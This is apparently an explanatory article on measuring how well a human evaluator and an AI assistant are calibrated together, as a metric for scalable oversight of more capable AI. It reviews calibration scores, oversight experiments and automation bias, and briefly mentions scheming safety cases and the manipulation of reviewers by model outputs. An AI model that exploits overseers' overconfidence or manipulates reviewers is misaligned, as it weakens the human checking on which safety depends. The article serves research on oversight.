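# Calibration of the Human-AI Pair as a Safety Metric for Scalable Oversight

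## What does it mean for a person and an AI to be calibrated together?

The calibration of the human-AI pair is a proposed measure of how well people can supervise AI systems with an AI's help. It compares how confident a person is in a judgement after consulting the assistant with how often judgements at that level of confidence are right. The more familiar measure covers the model alone, which should be right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence.

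Suppose an evaluator at a software company must decide whether some AI-written code is fit to ship. An AI assistant reads the code and reports no problems. The evaluator skims the assistant's notes, runs a couple of tests, and ends up 95% sure the code is sound. We can only tell whether 95% was the right number by looking at many such judgements. If the evaluator reaches 95% on 200 pieces of code and about 190 prove sound, the confidence matches the results. If only 160 do, the company has shipped 40 faulty pieces while expecting about ten.

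Real human-AI pairs can be overconfident. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people used a chatbot to help answer hard exam questions. On the 84 questions where the pooled confidence of four participants reached 99%, the top of the scale, their answer was right 81% of the time.

The measure belongs to scalable oversight (sometimes called "amplified oversight"), the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. Supervision here includes providing the labels and reward signals that train a model and deciding whether to use a particular output. Once a system outperforms the people checking it, they can't tell whether its work is right just by looking at it, so most proposals give the evaluator an AI to work with. The pair, meaning the evaluator and the AI that assists the evaluator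 or shares the judging, then judges whether an output passes.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often judgements are right, so it applies only to a collection of judgements. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define it relative to a rule for sorting cases into groups. A predictor is calibrated under that rule if its confidence in each group equals the true average rate in that group. The strictest rule puts every distinguishable case in its own group, so only a predictor that gives the exact odds for each case is calibrated. The loosest rule puts all cases in one group, so giving the overall average every time is enough. For example, an evaluator who knows that 70% of a model's answers are sound, and who says "70%" about every answer without reading it, is calibrated under the loosest rule.

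That evaluator is also useless, because their confidence is 70% whether an answer is good or bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, the tendency to be more confident when right than when wrong. Calibration also differs from accuracy. Someone who is always certain and right 90% of the time is more accurate than someone who says 60% and is right 60% of the time, but only the second person is calibrated.

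The calibration of a human-AI pair is easy to confuse with trust, partly because engineers were discussing "calibrated" trust in machines long before chatbots. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on why people rely on automation too much or too little. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can actually do. Overtrust leads people to misuse automation, as when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads people to leave automation unused, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so an operator can trust the automation without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch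 it on.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) still uses "trust calibration" in much this way. But an evaluator can trust the assistant the right amount and still be overconfident about the code. The evaluator may know that the assistant catches 80% of faults but overrate their own checking. Or the evaluator may treat the assistant's agreement as independent evidence when both relied on the same misleading comment in the code.

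### Forming the pair

An oversight arrangement can involve two AIs, one that produced the work under review and one that assists the evaluator. They may be separate systems, two copies of one model, or the same model in the same conversation. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the assistant was itself the system under study, and participants had to question an unreliable model to find out when to believe it. Using one model for both jobs is attractive if it is the most capable one available. But the overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors, a risk that *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* raises for AI overseers in general. The overseer would then approve the work where it is wrong, and the evaluator would become more confident without becoming more accurate. A calibration figure therefore holds for a particular kind of evaluator, assistant and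 system under review, and has to be measured again if any of them changes.

How the two judgements are combined also matters. Nalisnick and colleagues describe three basic workflows, of which assistance is by far the most popular. In assistance, the AI advises and the person decides, as when a radiologist uses image-analysis software before reading a scan. The confidence to score is the person's final confidence. The evaluator with the 95% judgement was working this way.

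In combination, the person and the AI each give an answer and a formula merges them. Suppose the AI estimates an 80% chance that an answer is sound, and past records show that the evaluator approves 90% of sound answers and 30% of faulty ones. If the evaluator approves this answer, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 92% (0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06)). This calculation is valid only if, among sound answers and among faulty ones, the evaluator's chance of approving doesn't depend on the AI's estimate. If the evaluator was just echoing the AI, the true chance is still 80%, and the formula overstates it by 12 points.

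The remaining workflow is routing, or delegation, in which a program decides item by item whose answer to use. In online moderation, for example, software often removes the obviously prohibited posts and a person rules on the ambiguous ones. Ideally, the router picks the person whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its own best answer. But the router must estimate the person's chance without access to everything the person sees. Each item carries the confidence of whoever answered it, so the pair's record mixes the person's record with the model's, in proportions that the router sets.

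### The proposal and its two versions

The proposal is to measure the calibration of whichever human-AI pair does the overseeing, instead of measuring the model's calibration alone and hoping that it carries over. The pair's confidence affects whether faults are caught. An unsure evaluator can usually run another test or get a second opinion, and can hold the output back in the meantime. When the pair accepts a faulty output with high confidence, nobody looks again, and if the verdict also serves as a training label, the model learns to produce more outputs like it. The hazard is therefore overconfident acceptance. Underconfidence wastes time and may keep a useful system out of use, but it lets few faults through.

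In a controlled study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent returned correct code, code with a fault that made a check fail, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when there was a visible failure, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that produced no evidence about the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. Because the researchers chose the defects, the study can't show how common such misses are in ordinary work. It does show confidence staying high when there is no outside signal of an error, and most oversight of a capable model would take place without such a signal.

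The modest version of the proposal, which requires little beyond extra experiments, is to report the pair's calibration beside the model's. A developer who publishes a model's calibration on a set of questions would also publish the calibration of people with stated expertise using a stated assistant on the same questions. *READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents in businesses. It reports how reliable a particular arrangement of people and AI is, how much supervision it needs and what it costs to run, rather than certifying the agent alone.

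The strong version is to require a set level of calibration before anyone relies on the oversight. For example, outputs accepted at 95% confidence might have to prove sound at least 93% of the time on tasks like those the system will do in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts AI-assisted oversight as one form of human oversight and would let developers relax approval requirements once agents have demonstrated reliability. Under the strong version, the agent's own track record wouldn't be enough, and it might even mislead. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their main study described checking an AI's work at first, then stopping once it was clearly doing a good job. If that is typical, a more reliable agent could leave people worse at catching the faults that remain, and only a test of the person and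 AI together would reveal it.

Something like the strong version would also answer part of a complaint about safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) faults Google DeepMind's argument for "unjustified reliance on human oversight". The argument did not adequately specify what the oversight consisted of in practice, and human reviewers are prone to automation bias (going along with the machine), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs. Requiring a certain level of calibration would make the reliance on human checking testable. It would not solve another problem the review raises, that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review, because even a well-calibrated pair can't catch errors in outputs it never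 sees.

### Where the idea comes from

In AI safety, the underlying aim goes back at least to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra wanted researchers to practise on existing models so that people could one day "meaningfully supervise (or justifiably trust)" models more capable than almost anyone at almost anything. She proposed sandwiching, in which people who know less than the model about a task supervise it, and experts who know more than the model check the result. Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experiment, with answer keys in place of experts. In their account, the non-experts aim both to do the task reliably and to build "justified confidence" that they are doing so.

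The second objective exists because experts can grade the work only until a model surpasses the best of them. After that, evaluators have only their own confidence to go on when deciding whether to proceed. Bowman and colleagues therefore reported calibration error for human-model teams alongside accuracy, so researchers have measured it since 2022, though only as a secondary result. Calibration is the easiest part of "justified" to measure, but it isn't the whole of it, because a pair can build up a good record for reasons that won't hold on the next task.

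Nobody appears to have proposed using the human-AI pair's calibration as a safety metric for scalable oversight, so the case for it has to draw on human-factors research on trust, the statistics of calibration, studies of AI-assisted decisions, and experiments on oversight itself. The nearest general proposal, in Min Hun Lee's *From Accuracy to Readiness* (2026), is to evaluate how ready the human-AI team is instead of how good the model is. Its dozen or so metrics include a "calibration gap" between confidence and correctness. But Lee focuses on training staff to use decision aids, such as those for clinical triage, and does not address models that are more capable than their supervisors.

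*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses Joint Activity Testing, which likewise tests people and AI together and deliberately includes cases where the AI is wrong. In one study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed patients from past intensive-care cases. Compared with working unaided, they distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A calibration measure would also show whether participants felt less sure in the cases where the AI misled them, which these performance figures don't capture.

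Within scalable oversight, the online essay *Can we trust the judge* comes closest. It proposes scoring human judges of AI debates on how well their confidence tracks the truth, using a statistic called meta-d′. The essay calls this calibration, but meta-d′ measures sensitivity. A judge who is 20 points too confident about everything could still score well if they were more confident in their right judgements than in their wrong ones.

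A person and an AI can be perfectly calibrated together even if the person checks nothing. If a model is right 95% of the time and the evaluator approves everything it produces with 95% confidence, the pair is perfectly calibrated, but only for as long as the model's error rate stays the same. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises a similar objection to measuring oversight by the judge's accuracy. Current models are already quite truthful, so a judge who accepts whatever a strong model says will look very accurate while providing no oversight. The paper instead scores an oversight method by how much better an AI does with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one.

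## How is the pair's calibration calculated, and what can the number hide?

Every calibration measure starts from a list of judgements, each with a stated probability and what turned out to be true. In oversight, the natural probability to record is the chance that an output is sound, and the truth comes from a reference answer, which researchers treat as correct when they score the judgements. The arithmetic is then easy, but choosing which probability to use takes more care because a human-AI pair produces several.

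Which probability counts as the pair's depends on the workflow. It is the person's final probability in assistance, the merged probability in combination, and the confidence of whoever answered in routing. In assistance, the person should state it after seeing the advice and before learning the correct answer. Studies often record other measures as well. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), which examines how an AI's stated confidence affects people's own, measured the calibration of participants' self-confidence and separately recorded their confidence in the final joint decision, which is the only one of the two that counts as the pair's.

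Routing can leave some items without a probability. The combination and routing methods that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse take only an answer from the person, partly because people tend to be bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Measuring a routed pair's calibration therefore requires asking the person for a probability on every item that reaches them.

Measured calibration also depends on whether confidence refers to the output or the verdict. An evaluator who rejects an output with 90% confidence is giving it a 10% chance of being sound. Suppose a pair accepts 100 outputs with 90% confidence, of which 80 are sound, and rejects another 100 with 90% confidence, all of them faulty. Its verdicts are right 180 times out of 200, or 90%, which matches its stated confidence. But the pair is ten points overconfident about acceptances and ten points underconfident about rejections, and the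 two errors cancel in the average. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that scoring each class separately prevents such cancelling. For oversight, this means scoring acceptances and rejections separately.

### The scores

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics. The most common is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the judgements into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of judgements that were right. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to the number of judgements in it:

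$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of judgements in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If the stated number is the chance that an output is sound, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of sound outputs in the bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the output is sound and 0 if it is faulty:

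$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version gives twice this number for yes-or-no questions, so readers need to know which version a paper uses. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested oversight by having people answer two-option questions with a language model's help. Their final answers scored 0.376 if they had seen the model's arguments and 0.329 if they had not. If those figures are on the usual 0-to-1 scale, both groups would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

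When several judgements share the same probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Each $k$ is a group of outputs that received the same probability $p_k$. The share of that group that proved sound is $o_k$, and the share of all outputs that are sound is $\bar{o}$. The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities are from the results. Resolution measures how much the share of sound outputs differs between groups, so it is large when the pair separates good outputs from bad ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common faults are, and the pair can't change it. Lane thinks this split is of little use for algorithms, which rarely give the same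 probability twice. It suits people better, since they tend to give round numbers such as 80% or 90%.

The logarithmic score is similar, but much harsher on confident mistakes:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

With the log score, calling a faulty output 90% likely to be sound adds 2.3 to the sum, calling it 99% likely adds 4.6, and calling it certain makes the score infinite. With the Brier score, going from 90% to 99% only raises the penalty from 0.81 to 0.98. The log score's harshness seems right for safety, but Lane warns that a few wrong labels can then dominate the result. A pair that was correctly certain would get an infinite penalty if the reference answer was wrong.

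AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates sound outputs from faulty ones. It is the chance that the pair gave a randomly chosen sound output a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Since only the order matters, AUROC would stay the same if the pair halved all its probabilities.

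The Brier and logarithmic scores are both "strictly proper". As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain, this means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, and only by doing so. For the Brier score this takes one line to show. If an evaluator believes that an output has probability $q$ of being sound and reports $p$, the expected penalty is

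$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Not every sensible-looking score works this way. If the penalty were the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, an evaluator who was 70% sure would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would pay to exaggerate.

ECE isn't proper either, because simply repeating the overall average earns a perfect score.

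### Three teams

Suppose three human-AI teams each review the same 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. Team A rates every output 90% likely to be sound. Team B rates 850 outputs at 98%, and 17 of these are faulty. It rates the other 150 at 45%, and 83 of these are faulty. Team C rates every output at 99%. The company uses any output rated at 95% or more without further checks.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
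|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.098 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.325 | 0.186 | 0.470 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Outputs accepted at 95% or more | 0 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Faulty outputs among them | – | 17 (2%) | 100 (10%) |

ECE does not distinguish Team A from Team B, although Team A has not singled out any faults and Team B has put 83 of the 100 into a small pile for a second look. The Brier score does, because it also takes resolution into account. The uncertainty part of the score is 0.09 for all three teams. Team B's resolution of 0.036 lowers its score to 0.054, while Team A's resolution is zero. Team C also has no resolution, and its miscalibration adds 0.008. Calibration should therefore be reported with a measure of discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery similarly argue that forecasts should be as sharp, or specific, as possible, subject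 to being calibrated.

But the Brier score barely distinguishes Team A from Team C, even though the difference between them is large for oversight. It also ignores the direction of the error. A fourth team that called every output 81% likely to be sound would have the same ECE (0.09) and Brier score (0.098) as Team C. But it would be nine points underconfident rather than overconfident, and none of its outputs would go through unchecked. The logarithmic score differs between the two teams, at 0.356 for the fourth team and 0.470 for Team C. A simpler remedy is to report the gap with its sign.

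The figure closest to safety is the error rate among confident acceptances, which is the share of faulty outputs among those the pair accepted with enough confidence that nobody would look again. Here it is 2% for Team B and 10% for Team C. The confidence threshold has to be fixed in advance, or a developer could pick whichever one makes the system look best. The error rate should be reported with the share of outputs accepted, because a pair can keep its error rate low by accepting almost nothing. It should also be reported with the share of all faults that got through, which is 17% for Team B.

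Even then, the rate doesn't show whether a fault got through because the person followed bad advice or ignored a good warning. Reliance measures distinguish these two cases.

Comparing scores across different sets of outputs is risky. If only 1% of outputs were faulty, a team with no ability to spot faults could give every output a 99% chance of being sound and get a Brier score of 0.0099, far better than Team B's. Gneiting and Raftery urge considerable care with such comparisons because some situations are easier to predict. One common adjustment is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a forecaster who always states the average. Team B's skill score is 40%. Skill scores are generally not proper, however, even when based on a proper score.

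Some baseline is still useful. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than random guessing with calibrated confidence.

### Bins, samples and scales

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports five ECE values for one model's confidences, ranging from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with twenty. Two adjusted sets of confidences kept their places in the ranking under every binning rule, so comparisons made with the same bins look fairly safe. But the choice of bins can change whether a model meets a fixed threshold. If a regulator required an ECE below 0.14, that model would pass with five bins and fail with ten.

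Bins can also hide errors that cancel out. If a pair is right 99% of the time when it says 91%, and 91% of the time when it says 99%, a single 90–100% bin with equal numbers of each shows 95% confidence and 95% accuracy. Narrower bins would expose the problem but leave fewer judgements in each. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of judgements gave consistently less biased estimates than bins of equal width, which put most cases in the top bin. But according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee a good estimate of true calibration error from a finite sample without making some assumptions.

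Some researchers average the gaps without weighting the bins by size. Bowman and colleagues did this in their oversight experiment, using one bin for each of the five confidence levels participants could choose, and reported a calibration error of 18 points for the pooled exam answers. Of those 100 answers, 84 were in the top bin, which had a gap of about 19 points, so the gaps in all the other bins depended on only 16 answers. Weighting by size would have given an error of at least 16 points (0.84 × 19), so the choice may not have mattered much in this case. It could matter a lot where the sparse bins are worse calibrated. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of image-labelling models, found that an unweighted error changed more than ordinary ECE as the number of bins changed, because extra bins can amplify the effect of sparsely filled regions.

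If disasters come from a rare kind of judgement, an average weighted by frequency will hide poor calibration on those judgements, so there is a case for ignoring the weights. Lane suggests that the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, may suit safety-critical uses best, but it becomes erratic when the test set is small.

Test sets are usually small because each judgement takes a person's time, and small test sets inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated pair makes 20 judgements at 80% confidence. Its accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 7 points through chance alone. With 500 judgements, the typical gap is about 1.4 points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate is too high even when the true binned error is zero, and that this bias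 grows with more bins or fewer samples.

This matters for the modest version of the proposal, in which a developer publishes the pair's calibration beside the model's. If the model's figure came from 10,000 questions and the pair's from 300, the pair would look worse even if the two were equally well calibrated. The developer could correct for the bias, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* does, or score the model on the same 300 questions. The error rate among confident acceptances is uncertain too. Team B's 2% is based on 17 faults, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 3.2%. Measuring rarer errors takes far larger samples.

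A fixed set of answers such as "60%" or "80%" avoids most of the trouble with bins, since each option can be its own bin, but it forces people to round their confidence. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues could choose 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Someone who was 90% sure had to pick 80% and look ten points underconfident, or pick 100% and look ten points overconfident. Such a scale also can't distinguish 95% from 99.9%, the range in which a company would decide whether to skip further checks.

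AI models also use confidence scales poorly, which affects any pair whose record includes the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 about two-thirds of the time and was right in 79% of those cases. Of the scales they tested, 0–5 was the worst for every model at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 0–20 was the best on average. They didn't test people, so the best scale for a human evaluator or a pair could well be different.

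### Which cases go into the average

Team A's perfect ECE could also hide overconfidence about the code where mistakes do the most harm, which is worse than a lack of discrimination. Suppose 800 of its outputs were routine code, of which 760 (95%) were sound, and 200 were security-critical code, of which 140 (70%) were sound. In total, 900 of the 1,000 outputs were sound, which matches the team's 90% confidence. But the team was 5 points underconfident about the routine code and 20 points overconfident about the security-critical code.

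Reporting each domain separately fixes this if somebody knows which domains to separate. Nalisnick and colleagues simulated a case in which people might not know. They merged a model's probability with a person's answer in the best possible way. The merged prediction had an ECE of zero within the groups of cases that the model could tell apart, but 0.14 within the groups that only the person could tell apart, or 0.09 when the model's and the person's information overlapped. The formula used only the person's answer, so it lost whatever the person knew about which group a case belonged to.

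The share of faulty outputs in the test matters just as much. Some oversight experiments make the AI argue for a wrong answer half the time, although a deployed model may be wrong far less often. Team B gave its 98% rating to about 93% of sound outputs and 17% of faulty ones. If half the outputs had been faulty and those two rates had stayed the same, only about 84% of the outputs it rated at 98% would have been sound, and a well-calibrated pair would have looked 14 points overconfident.

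Researchers can't simply reweight the results to match the error rate in real use, because people's habits change with the error rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, knowing in advance what share was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate fell as the share rose. Taking a majority vote of seven students made things worse at 10%, because most of them were making the same mistake.

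These students had no AI adviser, but evaluators checking a mostly reliable model are in a similar position. Suppose that only 1 output in 100 is faulty and that a team like Team B now lets half of the faults through. About 99.5% of the outputs it rates at 98% will be sound, so its calibration will look excellent, with the team only slightly underconfident, even though it misses half of the faults. The error rate among confident acceptances will also look excellent, so the share of faults that got through has to appear beside it.

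Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with feedback, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. People in the 50% condition missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. So a test with many planted errors may train evaluators to be more suspicious than they will be at work.

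Improving calibration can increase misses. In the 20% feedback condition, the researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to fit that person's record on the images with known answers. Individuals' miss rate rose from 35–40% to around 60%, while false alarms fell from 10–15% to about 3%. When most cells are healthy, an adjustment like this can pull a "55% cancerous" judgement below 50%. Adjusting the crowd's averaged judgements as well cut the miss rate to around 9%, so the harm depended on where in the process the researchers recalibrated.

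### Scoring the joint decisions

Another method skips the confidence figures and counts the errors that the person and the AI make between them. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, 2024) did this for the diagnosis of ovarian tumours. The study used 17,119 ultrasound images from 3,652 patients, with tissue results as the ground truth, and assessments by 66 doctors, about 14 for each examination.

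In their main set-up, the AI reads each case first. If its certainty is above a threshold, its diagnosis stands; otherwise, the case goes to a doctor. The joint error rate adds the errors on cases the AI kept to those on cases it passed on. Plotting this rate against the share of cases the AI keeps produces a curve. If the AI's certainty is no better than random at selecting cases for the doctor, the curve is a straight line between the doctors' error rate and the AI's. If the AI is unsure about the cases a doctor would diagnose better, the curve dips below both rates. The researchers drew a similar curve for F1, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that were correct.

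Researchers compared seven ways of training the AI or estimating its certainty. On cases like those in training, ECE ranged from 0.027 to 0.065, but a summary of joint F1 ranged only from 0.388 to 0.394. Anyone choosing a system by ECE would have passed over temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number. It ranked fifth of the seven on ECE but did best with doctors when each system used its ideal referral rate, which for temperature scaling was only about 5% of cases.

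For hospitals absent from the training data, however, the rankings by ECE and joint F1 nearly agreed. The supplement, *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, adds results for unfamiliar ultrasound machines, where the method with the second-worst ECE had the best joint score. All seven joint scores there were within 0.004 of one another, so I wouldn't read much into the order. Still, the comparison shows that a model's ECE was an unreliable guide to how well it would work with a doctor.

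Referring more cases to doctors improved the joint results up to a point, after which they got worse. With a new hospital or machine, that point shifted and the system needed more help from doctors. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar cases may not carry over to new settings.

The method measures the quality of the pair's decisions, not the pair's calibration, because the score doesn't use the doctors' confidence. The doctors' assessments also came from existing data, so no doctor was reacting to a referral or to the AI's opinion. In the assistance workflow, where the person sees the AI's answer before deciding, the AI's confidence can determine who decides and also change the person's judgement.

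## Why is a well-calibrated model not enough?

Testing whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge requires no human participants. One such test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. At its launch in November 2025, the test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed it to penalise guessing, because counting only right answers gives models a reason to attempt every question. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

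In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model that answered fewer questions correctly, had a rate of 4%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each had a rate of 50%. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

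These differences matter to anyone who relies on the answers. Out of 100 questions, Carbon would get 58 right and about 5 wrong, and decline 37. Opus 5.5's overall score of 48 implies that it would get about 65 right and 17 wrong. So roughly 93% of the answers Carbon gives would be right, compared with 79% of Opus's.

But the hallucination rate depends only on whether a model answers or declines, so it doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A model that attached 99% confidence to every answer would get the same rate as one whose confidence was accurate. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, nonetheless describes some models with low rates as having "strong calibration".

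The test also leaves out the person reading the answers. Suppose an evaluator could spot 15 of Opus's 17 wrong answers but none of Carbon's 5. The pair with Opus would accept 2 wrong answers, and the pair with Carbon would accept 5. The opposite could just as easily be true, and the benchmark doesn't measure which is. Adding stated probabilities wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead the person using it.

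### Calibrated scores that mislead a careful user

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, a well-calibrated model does not guarantee the best decisions. A person forms an opinion, sees the AI's probability, and then decides whether to act. The person may know things that the AI doesn't. The paper calls the person rational if higher confidence, whether their own or the AI's, never makes them less willing to act when everything else is the same. It shows that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sensible guide to the truth, yet every rational way of deciding does worse than the best possible one.

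Suppose an AI gives one of two estimates of the chance that a piece of code has a fault. A reviewer who knows the surrounding system has either low or high confidence that there is one. The four combinations are equally common.

| AI's score | Reviewer's confidence in a fault | True fault rate | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low (0.35) | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | High (0.65) | 0.4 | 0.525 |
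| 0.6 | Low (0.35) | 0.3 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | High (0.65) | 0.9 | 0.625 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. When it gives 0.4, 40% of the code is faulty. When it gives 0.6, 60% is faulty, which is the average of 30% when the reviewer's confidence in a fault is low and 90% when it is high. If the reviewer puts "low" at 35% and "high" at 65%, the reviewer is perfectly calibrated too. But when the reviewer's confidence is low, a higher score from the AI means a lower chance of a fault, 30% at a score of 0.6 compared with 40% at 0.4. This could happen if the AI gives 0.6 whenever it finds an unusual pattern that the reviewer can recognise as harmless or dangerous, and the reviewer's hunches carry no information when the pattern is absent.

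The harm depends on the threshold for action. Suppose a full audit is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 35%. The best policy is then to audit everything except the code in the third row. A reviewer with low confidence would have to order an audit when the AI's score is 0.4 and skip it when the score is 0.6, and no sensible reviewer would do that without seeing this table. If the threshold is 50%, the problem disappears, because only the code in the bottom row should be audited and an ordinary rule identifies it.

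The pair is also less well calibrated than either member. If the reviewer averages the two forecasts, the result is off by 2.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 27.5 points in the four rows. The expected calibration error is then 0.15, compared with zero for each member alone.

A better model of the usual kind wouldn't necessarily fix this problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even when the AI's score is the exact probability given everything the AI can see. The score is right on average over people's opinions, but it may be wrong once we know what a particular person thinks.

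Their remedy is to calibrate the AI against the person's own confidence. They call the AI's scores "human-aligned" if the true rate never falls when the score and the person's confidence each rise or stay the same. When that holds, at least one rational policy is as good as any policy could be, and small violations reduce performance by only a proportionally small amount. Calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence, an application of multicalibration, is one way to achieve this. In the example, a reviewer with low confidence would then see 0.3 instead of 0.6, and a reviewer with high confidence would see 0.9.

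To adjust its score for the reviewer's opinion, the system has to ask for the reviewer's confidence before it shows a score. It also needs past cases that record the reviewer's confidence, the AI's score and the right answer, and the number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the number of confidence levels. Because the adjusted score already takes the reviewer's opinion into account, a reviewer who treats it as independent evidence and averages it with their own view will count that view twice.

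The evidence that alignment helps in practice is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people in the United States, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes from census data. The AI's scores were closest to human-aligned on the cities task, where the largest violation of alignment was about 1 percentage point. This was also the only task on which people with AI advice separated the two possible answers better than the AI alone (AUROC 0.847 against 0.844).

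That margin is tiny, and the AI's ordinary calibration error was also lowest on the cities task, so better ordinary calibration could explain it. The other tasks don't fit this pattern well either. Alignment was worst on the census task, with a violation of 30 points, but people with advice nearly matched the AI there (0.799 against 0.800). On the paintings task, the largest violation was only 6 points, but people with advice fell well short of the AI (0.820 against 0.867). The researchers urge caution because they compared different tasks and never tested aligned and unaligned scores on the same one.

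### Overconfidence on purpose

If people misread calibrated scores, another option is to distort the scores until people react correctly. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this on the same four tasks in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI's. It was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

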